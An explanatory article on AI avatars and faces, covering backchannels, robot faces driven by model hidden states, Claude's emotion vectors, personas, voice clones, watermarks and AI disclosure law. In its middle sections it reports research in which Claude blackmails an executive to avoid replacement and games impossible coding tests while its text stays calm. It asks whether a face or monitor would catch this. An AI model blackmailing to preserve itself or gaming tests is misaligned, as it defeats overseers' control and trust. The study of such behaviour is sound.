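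OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes Kim's replies, but Kim's emotional expressions come from a separate program called WASABI. It simulates an emotional state that drifts back to neutral when nothing happens. Kim's face can therefore show WASABI's state accurately while revealing little about what GPT-4.1 is about to write.

"Thinking" animations suggest more than a listening animation does. In *Wait for It*, Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026) had 18 people use virtual-reality headsets to chat in a café with Alex, a character whose replies came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after about two seconds. In one session, Alex idled during the delay. In the others, a loading spinner appeared above his head, he said a filler such as "Hmm" that the software picked at random from 24 recordings, or he either tapped his fingers on the table or folded his arms and looked around. Participants then rated Alex and the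 wait on five-point scales.

| During the delay | How alive Alex seemed | How human he seemed | How distracting the wait was | "Made the wait feel shorter" (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 3.67 | 3.33 | – | – |
| Spinner | 3.39 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Spoken filler | 3.44 | 3.39 | 2.78 | 3 |
| Thinking gesture | 4.22 | 3.83 | 1.89 | 4 |

The gestures clearly beat the spinner. Their lead over idling wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and most participants were university students, so the result is only suggestive.

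All three cues appeared because the participant had stopped talking and Gemini hadn't answered yet. Whether Alex tapped his fingers or folded his arms didn't depend on what Gemini was computing. Participants preferred a thoughtful pose, which suggests that somebody is considering the question, to a spinner, which suggests only that a machine is busy. One said it "felt polite to wait" when Alex looked as if he was thinking.

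Arora and colleagues advise designers to hide the system and show the character during delays of less than three or four seconds. That seems harmless in a café scene, but it would be worse in the insurance call if the agent had confirmed a request without passing it on, as some developers reported of GPT-Live-1. The agent could then look thoughtful while no program was working on the claim. A developer could prevent this by starting the gesture only when the second model accepts the job and ending it when the result comes back. Customers would still see a natural-looking wait, and the gesture would show that the second model was working on their request.

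### What "mhmm" is evidence of

People's backchannels change with how well they are following the speaker. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025), a study of conversations with people who use communication aids, describes a man who said "yeah" and "gotcha" often while he was getting used to his partner's way of speaking, and less often as he became comfortable. Another listener repeated her partner's words after almost every phrase, and the partner confirmed each repetition with a tiny nod. Unlike "mhmm", repeating the words lets the speaker catch mistakes.

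In a full-duplex model, a backchannel such as "mhmm" can have a precise link to the hidden state. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to two such models. At each step, the network uses the model's hidden state to compute the probability that a listener would start a backchannel in the next step. If this probability reaches a threshold set by the developer, the software inserts a marker into the model's text stream, and the model continues with "yeah", "uh-huh" or "right". The small network learned from recorded telephone calls, where a backchannel begins in only about 1% of the steps.

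The model's timing is very good. The researchers took 35 short clips of real conversation, each with one backchannel, and made two more versions of each clip, one with the model's backchannel and one with the original moved to a random point. Raters scored each backchannel out of five for how appropriate it was. The human ones averaged 4.34 and the model's 4.37. The random ones still averaged 3.77, so even a randomly placed "uh-huh" sounds fairly attentive.

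The developer can make the model seem more or less attentive by changing the threshold. When Züfle and colleagues lowered it from the normal setting to the most talkative one, the larger model's backchannels became almost three times as frequent, but the model also took over the conversation in 77% of the test's artificial pauses, up from 58%. The backchannels increased even though the speaker was no easier to follow. The "mhmm" depends on a state that could be described as "people usually say something here", and people also say "mhmm" when they have stopped following.

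What the model does next is a better test of understanding. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan et al., 2026) tested 14 speech models and scored both the timing of a backchannel and whether the model's later behaviour fitted it. For example, a model that makes a doubtful noise should go on to ask a relevant question. Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained specifically to backchannel, did so properly in 31.0% of the cases that called for it, and its later behaviour fitted 43.5% of those backchannels. No other model backchannelled properly in more than 6.2% of cases, so the other models' scores for later behaviour rest on very few examples.

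The same gap appeared when the models were speaking and the user briefly said something that called for a shorter or simpler answer, but not for the model to stop. The models correctly kept talking in 85% to 89% of these cases, but only about 5% of the continued answers became shorter or simpler as required. Dong and colleagues conclude that models often learn when to perform an action without learning what should follow from it. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the follow-through and may have misjudged some cases, but the 5% rate is low enough that the conclusion could still hold despite many such errors.

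An "mhmm" from the insurance agent is therefore decent evidence that it is receiving the customer's audio, but weak evidence that it has understood the claim. To check its understanding, the customer can ask it to repeat the details.

### How Emo-H2A drives a face from hidden states

A more ambitious idea is to connect the face directly to the numbers the language model computes as it writes. Most robots with language models instead wait for the reply and then have a model choose an expression to go with the text.

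In *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025), GPT-4 generates the facial expressions of a storytelling robot. It splits a story at its emotional turns, describes a suitable face for each part and writes the code that draws it. A 500-word story takes about seven minutes to prepare. Fifteen listeners estimated, on average, that the face suited the story 72% of the time. When the robot looks frightened, it is because GPT-4 generated that expression to suit the story, much as an actor looks frightened to suit a script.

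In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot face, built at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, that takes its expression from the hidden state at every token rather than from a label. The method relies on the table *W*, which turns hidden states into token scores. Each token's row of numbers in *W* serves as a kind of word vector.

The researchers start with a published list of words that people have rated for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are. They take the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative words that are single tokens, and average the rows of each group. The valence axis is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

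v = (e₊ − e₋) / ‖e₊ − e₋‖

Here e₊ is the average for the positive words and e₋ the average for the negative ones. At each token, the program scales the hidden state *h* to length one, multiplies it by the axis and adjusts the result to a scale from −1 to 1:

z = clip(s × (v · h/‖h‖) + b, −1, 1)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The constants *s* and *b* adjust the scale for a particular model, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. The researchers build two more axes the same way, for arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). None of this requires training another network.

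A toy example with two numbers per word shows how it works. Suppose "happy" is (3, 6) and "wonderful" is (5, 4), so the positive average is (4, 5). If "sad" is (2, 0) and "awful" is (0, 2), the negative average is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the axis is (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose the hidden state is (4, 3) as the agent says it is glad to help. Scaled to length one, this is (0.8, 0.6), and with *s* = 1 and *b* = 0 the valence is

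0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

A few words later, as the agent reaches the bad news, the hidden state is (3, −4). Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, −0.8), and the valence falls to 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

The model scores a word as a possible next token by multiplying a hidden state by that word's row. Apart from the scaling, the valence in the formula is therefore the average score of the positive words minus the average score of the negative words. The face brightens when pleasant words score higher on average and darkens when unpleasant ones do, whether or not the model chooses any of them.

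The program then turns valence and arousal into a blend of seven basic expressions, such as 60% happiness and 40% surprise, and moves the face's 29 motors to match. It calculates dominance but doesn't use it for the face. The step from hidden state to motor command takes 0.7 milliseconds per token.

### How well the robot's face followed the model

The researchers filmed the robot acting out 20 replies and used separate software to estimate valence and arousal from the video. Whenever the commanded valence shifted noticeably within two seconds, they checked whether the filmed face shifted the same way. It did 87.5% of the time for valence and 69.6% for arousal, compared with 50% for guessing.

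Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of Xpress, an earlier method that gives each finished reply one of six emotion labels, and a shuffled version of the robot's own commands. None of these got above 50% on valence. But every method was scored against the commands Liu and colleagues' own system computed, and Xpress, which chooses expressions from the text, wasn't designed to match those commands. The 87.5% shows that the motors and silicone skin carry out the commands well, but not that the commands describe the model's state better than a label would.

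The speed advantage is clearer. The face first moved after 0.96 seconds, compared with about 10 to 20 seconds for the label-based methods using GPT-4o-mini. Those methods have to wait for the complete reply, which took a long time on the robot's small computer. Faster hardware would shrink the gap, but the label would still arrive after the words.

To check that the face responded to more than individual words, the researchers gave the model 200 sets of three short sentences. In each set, the first sentence paired a cheerful remark with a happy situation, the second paired the same remark with a bad situation, which made it sarcastic, and the third paired the bad situation with an openly negative remark. The sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower on valence than the sincere one. The key positive word alone, such as "well", scored 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version.

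This is good evidence that context matters. It is weaker evidence that the model detects insincerity, because the sarcastic sentences also describe something unpleasant, which alone could lower the valence. The model was also reading these sentences rather than writing them.

Twenty people then judged silent videos of the robot. They identified its expression correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for expressions that the researchers had set by hand. In another task, participants read a sentence whose emotion changed partway through and picked the video that matched it best. They chose the face driven by hidden states in 83.5% of trials, the shuffled version in 11.5% and a fixed expression in 5.0%. Because they could read the sentence, the study tested whether the face suited the text, not whether it revealed anything that wasn't in the text.

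All the robot tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only about half a billion parameters. The researchers found similar axes in five larger models, up to eight billion parameters, but didn't connect those to the robot. They also didn't alter the hidden state to see whether the face and the model's decisions would change together. The best evidence about decisions comes from a study of a much larger model that had no face.

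### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of emotion-like patterns inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "blissful" to "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each one about characters feeling that emotion, without using the word itself. They then recorded the hidden states as Claude processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector for each word, a direction in the hidden states that goes with that emotion. They took most of their readings about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, where the model seems to represent the emotion that will shape its next words.

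The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user said they felt great, reported taking Tylenol for pain, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose in the message, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before Claude's reply.

The researchers tested whether the vectors influence behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs. In one test, an early, unreleased version of the model played Alex, an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, Alex tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. A faithful display needs this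 kind of experiment, because it shows that the state drives behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

None of this implies that Claude feels desperate, as Sofroniew and colleagues note. It also isn't clear whose desperation the vector represents. In the blackmail test, it first rose sharply when the model read the executive's panicked email begging a colleague for secrecy, and rose again when the model planned its threat. When Claude writes a story, the vectors reflect the characters' emotions. An AI insurance agent whose face displayed this vector might look desperate because its own work was failing, or because the customer was describing a house fire.

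The model has partly separate patterns for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, so a display could perhaps filter out the customer's emotions. Filtering out those of fictional characters would be harder, because the researchers found no emotion pattern specific to the assistant. The model seems to produce the assistant persona with the same mechanisms it uses for any other character it writes.

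The researchers also looked for a mood that persists while the conversation is about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues, including ones where the speaker was hiding the emotion, and it identified the hidden emotions 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A person who has had bad news often looks sad for the rest of the day, but an avatar may have no lasting mood to display, or at least none that these methods can find.

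Anthropic controls access to Claude's hidden states, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies the approach to two small models that anyone can download, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It uses stories written by each model, which helps separate patterns that belong to a model from patterns that come from the stories.

### Cheating without visible desperation

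The most important case for a display comes from an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required a function that could add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function took about five times too long. However, the lists in the tests contained evenly spaced numbers, which a simple formula can sum almost instantly.

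Without steering, Claude used this loophole in 30% of runs. With a small amount of "desperate" added, it did so every time. In one such run, it wrote a function that checked ten numbers, assumed the rest followed the pattern and applied the formula. The function passed the tests but would return a wrong sum for any list that broke the pattern outside those ten numbers. Across all seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted.

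The text of that run showed no clear sign of desperation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the reasoning as "composed and methodical". Suppressing "calm" also increased cheating, but it filled the text with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", so a reader would have seen warning signs only in the second transcript.

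Steering is artificial, but the "desperate" vector behaved similarly without it. In an unsteered run that ended in cheating, the vector's activation rose as Claude's attempts failed, was high when Claude settled on the loophole, and dropped once the tests passed.

### Whether a face would have caught the cheating

Neither research team connected Claude to a face, so this is an inference from their methods. A face like Emo-H2A's would probably have missed Claude's internal state in the composed run. It responds to the model's lean toward pleasant or unpleasant words. Claude was writing about lists, formulas and test cases, where the likely next words were neutral, so the face would have been close to neutral too.

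The face might have changed briefly, because the reading includes words that the model scores but doesn't output. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "desperate" vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" and lowers those of "pleased" and "enjoying". A strong enough push from this vector could therefore make the face look gloomier while the text stayed calm, but an observer couldn't have distinguished this from the effect of an unpleasant topic.

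Valence is also the wrong thing to measure. In the blackmail test, steering the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while suppressing "nervous" increased it and made the model sound confident. Measuring arousal as well might help, but a confident model about to blackmail someone could easily have a relaxed face.

A face driven directly by the "desperate" vector would have done better. In the steered runs, it would only have shown what the researchers had added themselves. In the unsteered run, it would have looked more desperate as tests failed, which might have prompted a supervisor to check the code. It would also have produced false alarms, because the same vector rose in another session when Claude merely noticed that it had used much of its token budget. A labelled graph would show the vector's level more precisely than a worried face and be less likely to make viewers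 feel sorry for the software.

### How people respond to a display of hidden states

Even an accurate display is of limited use if viewers misread it or don't act on it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) of the MIT Media Lab tested such a display on ordinary users. They recruited 80 adults in the United States and asked each to design an emotional support chatbot by writing its instructions. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

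The researchers had calculated a vector for each of eight personality dimensions, such as empathetic versus unempathetic and sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) versus honest. Much as with the emotion vectors, they averaged the model's hidden states over responses that showed a trait and subtracted the average over responses that showed its opposite. They then projected the hidden state at the end of a participant's instructions onto each vector, which gave scores for 16 traits before the chatbot responded.

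All participants first predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait. One group then saw the scores as a circular chart, with longer wedges for stronger traits, while the other group saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups had ten minutes to chat and could revise their instructions as often as they liked.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores.

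The finding depends on how accurate the scores are. The researchers tested them on instructions written to produce a set level of each trait. That level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other dimensions, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The researchers also had to convert participants' ratings to a different scale, and they acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme. Some of the apparent errors could therefore come from the measurement.

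Participants rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05. But it didn't change what they did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar personalities. Those who saw the chart were also no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour.

The chart did raise trust in the chatbot. At the end, participants who had seen it rated their trust 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant, and trust didn't grow significantly more in one group than in the other during the study. The result is still awkward, because the two groups had built much the same chatbots. Seeing inside the system seems to have reassured people regardless of what they saw.

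One participant used the chart as its designers intended. This participant had asked for honesty, noticed that the chart gave it little weight, and then saw the chatbot present false information. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy for most people to need the warning, and that ten minutes was too short to learn how to use the chart. Both explanations are plausible. Participants also didn't predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether they had understood it.

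A face would be harder to interpret than a labelled chart and could mislead viewers. When Sofroniew and colleagues boosted Claude's "loving" vector, the model became more sycophantic. One user feared that their paintings predicted disasters, and the model called this a "profound gift". A face that accurately displayed the vector would have looked warm at that moment, and the user would probably have taken the warmth as a reason to believe the answer.

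### Showing the state or softening it

Anthropic argues that models should express such states visibly. It warns that if developers train a model not to show negative emotion, the underlying patterns may remain and the model may learn to mask them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of deception. This is a reasoned concern rather than an experimental finding, but the cheating run makes it more plausible, because the model's text stayed calm while the vector was active.

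People often soften, delay or suppress their expressions out of tact, but Liu and colleagues' robot shows its reading at once. The team plans to add an optional stage between the reading and the motors that can weaken an expression, delay it or switch it off. This is needed because an AI insurance agent should not look disgusted while a customer describes an injury, even if its face accurately reflects unpleasant words among the model's candidates.

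The two positions concern different parts of the system, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's warning is about training, which changes the model. The planned stage would change only the signal sent to the face, leaving the hidden state and the original reading intact. An engineer could record both and see exactly what the software had removed.

The face could become misleading again if companies train the model on how people react to it. Customers may give better ratings to calls with a cheerful agent. Training on those ratings could teach the model to produce hidden states that register as cheerful, without changing how it decides claims. The face would still match the reading of those states, but the reading would no longer be good evidence of how the model decides.

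Companies may well be tempted to soften a face that shows a system's internal state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the later stages of Claude's training had made its internal representations of "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and those of "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Few insurers would give a customer-service agent a face that showed this. If an insurer softened the expression, its engineers could still look up the original reading, but customers would see a pleasant face and couldn't tell how much of the pleasantness the software had added.

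## Which system, and whose likeness, is behind the face

Even if the insurance agent's face reliably showed an internal state, the customer would still need to know which system was in that state. The agent keeps one name and one face throughout the call, but behind them there may be several models, a model the insurer installed the night before, or a person in another country.

### One model with many faces, one voice with many models

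Engadget reports that every character in Google's Live Avatar library ran on Gemini 3.8 Live at launch. Suppose one insurer picks a grey-haired man and a rival picks a cartoon owl. A customer who doubts the man's explanation of a legal term and asks the owl for a second opinion may get the same mistake, because both run on the same model.

When a user talks to ChatGPT by voice, GPT-Live holds the conversation and delegates harder questions to another model. According to OpenAI's system card, delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it. Two answers in the same voice can therefore come from models with different training, and the user can't tell by listening which model produced each answer.

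Asking an agent which system it runs on can't settle the question, because a model's answer about its own name comes from its training data and instructions, like its other answers. Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 language models for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) and found that seven gave confused answers about their own identity, such as claiming to be another company's model.

### A new model behind a familiar persona

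In July OpenAI put GPT-Live behind ChatGPT's existing voices. Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change with statistics. For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin repeatedly sent the same prompts to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to reference copies of those models. They tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. In 11 of 31 cases, the service's answers differed from those of the reference copy.

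The cause may be harmless, such as a compressed copy that costs less to run. The method needs a reference copy, which outsiders have only for models that anyone can download. It also needs many answers to the same question, and a customer on a call hears only one.

Users do notice some changes without any statistics. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app for AI companions, removed erotic roleplay but left the companions' names and avatars in place. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users tended to feel that their companion had become somebody else, and this feeling predicted that they would mourn the old one and value the new one less. (The next section deals with such attachments.)

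These users judged their companion by its behaviour, which had changed in a way they cared about and could see. Its unchanged face didn't persuade them that they were still talking to the same companion. But if an insurer installed a model that chatted exactly like the old one but rejected more claims, each customer would see only their own claim and have nothing to compare it with.

### A person behind the robot

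Sometimes a hidden person is helping to operate what appears to be an AI system. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people assisted them remotely. When one guest asked a robot how much of it was AI, the voice replied that it couldn't disclose that.

The robotics company 1X was open about using human operators when it began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session in which an operator sees through its cameras and moves its arms. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

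People usually worry about mistaking a machine for a person, but mistaking a person for a machine matters too. Someone who thinks they are alone with a robot may undress, or leave a bank statement on the table, in front of a stranger. A buyer of NEO agrees that a person could be watching, but a visitor may have no idea.

Researchers also use hidden operators, a technique they call the Wizard of Oz method. In *Not Some Random Agent*, Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020) used it to simulate a future in which robots host several AI agents. Forty-eight participants, in pairs, visited a mock clinic, shop and hotel and met a cardboard robot with a tablet for a head. Depending on the scenario, the robot hosted one agent or a separate personal agent for each visitor. Every agent had its own name, voice and profile picture, but the same researcher operated all of them.

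### Agents that change bodies or share one

That work followed *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (Luria, Reig and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether an agent should stay in one body, as people do, or use its ability to move between bodies. The study distinguished "re-embodiment", in which an agent moves from one body to another, from "co-embodiment", in which it moves into a body that already houses another agent.

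*Robot Embodiment & Re-Embodiment*, a poster by the same team (Zimmerman, Steinfeld and colleagues), describes the scenarios. Eighteen participants acted out visits to a licensing office, a hospital and a café, checked on work from home, and talked to a home agent about chores while riding in a self-driving car. They were comfortable with agents that changed bodies, and found the service smoother when one agent stayed with them from step to step. They had more doubts when a task called for expertise. For example, an agent that has just taken someone's coffee order may not seem qualified to discuss their x-ray, even though a separate medical agent could be running on the same model.

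Participants struggled to make sense of two agents in one body, and it made some of them uncomfortable. The poster also raises a privacy problem. Suppose someone's home assistant knows their medical history and also answers from the speaker in a hotel room. The guest may not know whether the hotel now has access to that history. Because the voice is familiar, the guest may assume that nothing has changed, although a different company may own the microphone.

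*Migratable AI* (2020) separates two things that can move with an agent from one body to another, its identity and the information the user has given it. Each of 72 participants began a task with an agent in one body and continued with an agent in another. The second agent either kept the first one's identity or presented itself as someone new, and either knew what the user had already said or didn't. Keeping either the identity or the information raised people's trust in the agent and their sense of its competence, and ratings were highest when the agent kept both.

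The result means that a familiar name and voice can earn a system some trust regardless of what it remembers. With language models, a developer can easily give a new session the same persona and voice, but the session may lack the oldest part of a long conversation, as can happen with GPT-Live. A customer who hears the same agent can't tell what it has lost.

### Whom people blame

*Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether how a robot presents itself changes whom people hold responsible for its mistakes. The robot had wheels, a camera for a head and an arm with a gripper. Twelve participants met it as a single agent called Ping. Another twelve met it as two agents, Ping and Pong, who said "we" and shared the whole body. For the last twelve, Ping had the head and wheels and Pong had the arm, with a $10 speaker at the wrist for Pong's voice. Pong's voice was Ping's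 at a slightly higher pitch.

As planned, the robot then failed to grasp one block and dropped another off the table during a sorting task. Eight of the twelve participants who had met Pong as the arm blamed Pong alone. When the two shared the body, eight of twelve blamed both. Changing a few pronouns in the same script and adding a cheap speaker had shifted the blame.

The effect was weaker in the other task, where the robot swept everyone's blocks off the table. Seven of the twelve blamed Pong, the arm, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Moore and colleagues suggest that people saw the error as shared, because the sweep also involved turning the base, which belonged to Ping.

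Evidence that separate personas protect trust is weaker. The main analysis found no effect of separate personas on how competent or trustworthy people considered the robot. The researchers then noticed that four participants seemed to have confused the two names, and swapped those participants' answers. With those answers swapped, Pong's competence rating fell from 5.91 to 4.62 on a nine-point scale during the study, while Ping's showed no clear drop. This is a reason to repeat the experiment with names that are easier to tell apart.

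Moore and colleagues nevertheless see an opportunity for designers to assign the tasks most likely to fail to a small, specialised persona, so that users keep trusting the rest of the system. This could be useful if the personas correspond to real components, since a user who knows that the arm is unreliable can still rely on what the head says. But an insurer could also use one model to play both a friendly agent that apologises for refusals and a stern "policy checker" that takes the blame for them.

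All twelve people who met Ping alone blamed Ping. On the questionnaire, participants could blame a persona or nobody, or both personas in the other groups, but not the people who had built and programmed the robot. The researchers had planned the failures, and a hidden experimenter triggered some of the robot's actions. Participants might have blamed those people if they had known about them and had the option.

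People may also separate a robot's identity from its body when they decide whom to trust, but the evidence is unsettled. Bejarano and Williams (2024) point out that the robots' apparent gender may have affected an earlier test of the idea.

A persona can't be held legally responsible for what it says. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. A customer who wants to complain about the insurance agent therefore needs the insurer's name more than the agent's.

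### Imitated voices

A persona's voice can also change into someone else's. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in testing in which the model began to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's.

A speech-native model predicts what comes next from the audio so far, which includes the tester's speech. Continuing in the tester's voice is one plausible way to extend the recording, so the model could imitate the tester without being asked, much as a text model may start writing the user's next message.

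OpenAI trained GPT-4o on replies in approved voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also added a separate program that compared the model's voice with the chosen one during the call and cut off the output if they didn't match. In OpenAI's English tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, but 4% of the replies it flagged were in the right voice.

Impersonation seems to be less of a problem in GPT-Live itself. OpenAI's testers found that it followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation even without additional safeguards. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live uses only predefined voices, and OpenAI has added safeguards against imitating a real person.

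A preset voice can still remind listeners of somebody. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew "Sky", one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded eerily like her. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actress and that it had not intended a resemblance. A program that compares the output with an approved recording would not have flagged the resemblance, because Sky was the approved voice.

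### Borrowed faces

Google's consumer app lets people make an avatar with their own face. A reporter for Android Authority made one and found its expressions and tone of voice realistic enough to fool most acquaintances. Users must be at least 18, and the account owner must be physically present during setup.

Google lets only approved companies make custom characters for Live Avatar. Approval gives Google a company to hold to its terms, but doesn't by itself show that an employee agreed to the use of their face, or that the company will stop using it when the employee leaves. The other check, requiring the owner's presence, makes it harder to use a stranger's photograph.

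Criminals don't have to use a service with such checks. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the message that came before the call, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces.

### Whether listeners can detect a cloned voice

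For *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues played people recordings of real and AI-generated voices. Participants judged the real voices to be human 62% of the time, clones of real people 58% of the time, and generic AI voices, which didn't copy anyone in particular, 41% of the time.

The gap between 62% and 58% is too small to be of use. If half of all calls came from clones, a voice that a listener judged to be human would really be human with a probability of

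0.62 / (0.62 + 0.58) = 52%

which is hardly better than the 50% the listener started with.

In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly recognized an AI-generated voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time.

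Both experiments used short recordings. In a live call, the listener can ask about something only the real person would know, or hang up and dial a number they already have. These checks don't depend on the sound of the voice, so they will still work as clones improve.

### How a watermark works

Companies now add hidden marks to generated speech and video so that software can identify it as AI-generated when people can't. According to TechRadar's *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars*, Google puts its SynthID watermark into the sound and picture of Live Avatar. OpenAI has been adding SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio since July 31, 2026.

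A simple watermark illustrates the principle. Take one second of speech as a list of *n* numbers, *x*, and a secret list *w* of the same length, whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. The software adds a small multiple of the secret list to the speech:

y = x + a w

To find the mark, the detector multiplies each entry of *y* by the matching entry of *w* and takes the average:

average of (y × w) = a + average of (x × w)

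The watermark contributes exactly *a*, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The speech contributes almost nothing, because the random signs make its entries mostly cancel. Its contribution is usually about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of the entries in *x*.

Suppose σ is 1, *a* is 0.03 and the second of speech contains 24,000 measurements. The remainder is then about 0.0065, so the watermark is more than four times as large and the detector can find it easily. A listener would struggle to hear the watermark because it has about a thousandth of the power of the speech that covers it. But a tenth of a second contains only 2,400 measurements, so the remainder grows to about 0.02 and the detector can no longer detect the watermark reliably, which means a one-word answer may be too short to check.

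SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed list. According to Google DeepMind, which introduced the audio version in 2023, the software converts the sound into a spectrogram, adds the watermark to it and converts the result back into a waveform. The company designed the watermark to survive common changes such as added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed.

Detecting a watermark requires knowing what to look for, so the company that adds the watermark usually decides who can check for it. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks supported audio files for its marks, and lets other organisations build the check into their own software. This helps a journalist who has received a suspicious recording.

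The mark doesn't help the insurance customer during the call, because the customer can't hear it and has no file to upload. They would have to record part of the call and submit it to the right company's tool. A phone app could in principle run a detector continuously and show a warning, but the phone line may remove part of the signal before it reaches the app.

A negative result from a watermark check is weak evidence, because a criminal can use a generator that doesn't add one. A positive result is much stronger, but it shows only that a certain company's software produced the sound. It doesn't identify the insurer, the persona's instructions or the model that assessed the claim.

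### Disclosure rules in the European Union

In the European Union, companies must provide both a notice that people can perceive and a mark that machines can detect. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

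The Commission published guidelines on July 20 that interpret the exception narrowly. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* lists some of their examples: an AI-controlled character in a single-player video game needs no notice, but a robotic pet that imitates a real animal does. A realistic avatar in an immersive environment may also need one, especially if children or elderly people use it. An agent that acts on somebody's behalf must also disclose whom it represents. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* adds that an AI phone line must give its notice aloud at the start and repeat it during longer calls.

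Providers also have to mark generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before August had until December 2 to comply, so the duty now applies to older systems too.

A company that uses a deepfake must disclose it separately. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be able to understand the disclosure without a technical tool, so a hidden watermark isn't enough. The definition of a deepfake covers people who could plausibly exist as well as those who do, so a photorealistic clerk generated by Google's software isn't automatically exempt. Whether the clerk counts as a deepfake also depends on whether viewers would take it for authentic. The Act doesn't apply to someone who makes a deepfake purely for private purposes.

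Breaches of Article 50 of the EU AI Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An insurance customer in Europe should therefore learn at the start that the agent is an AI and that it works for the insurer. Article 50 doesn't require the insurer to name the model or tell customers when it replaces the model.

### Disclosure rules in the United States and China

American rules depend on the state and on what the bot is for. Since 2019 California has banned bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot they could mistake for a human. Davis Polk's *California And New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025) also mentions disclosure laws in Texas and Utah.

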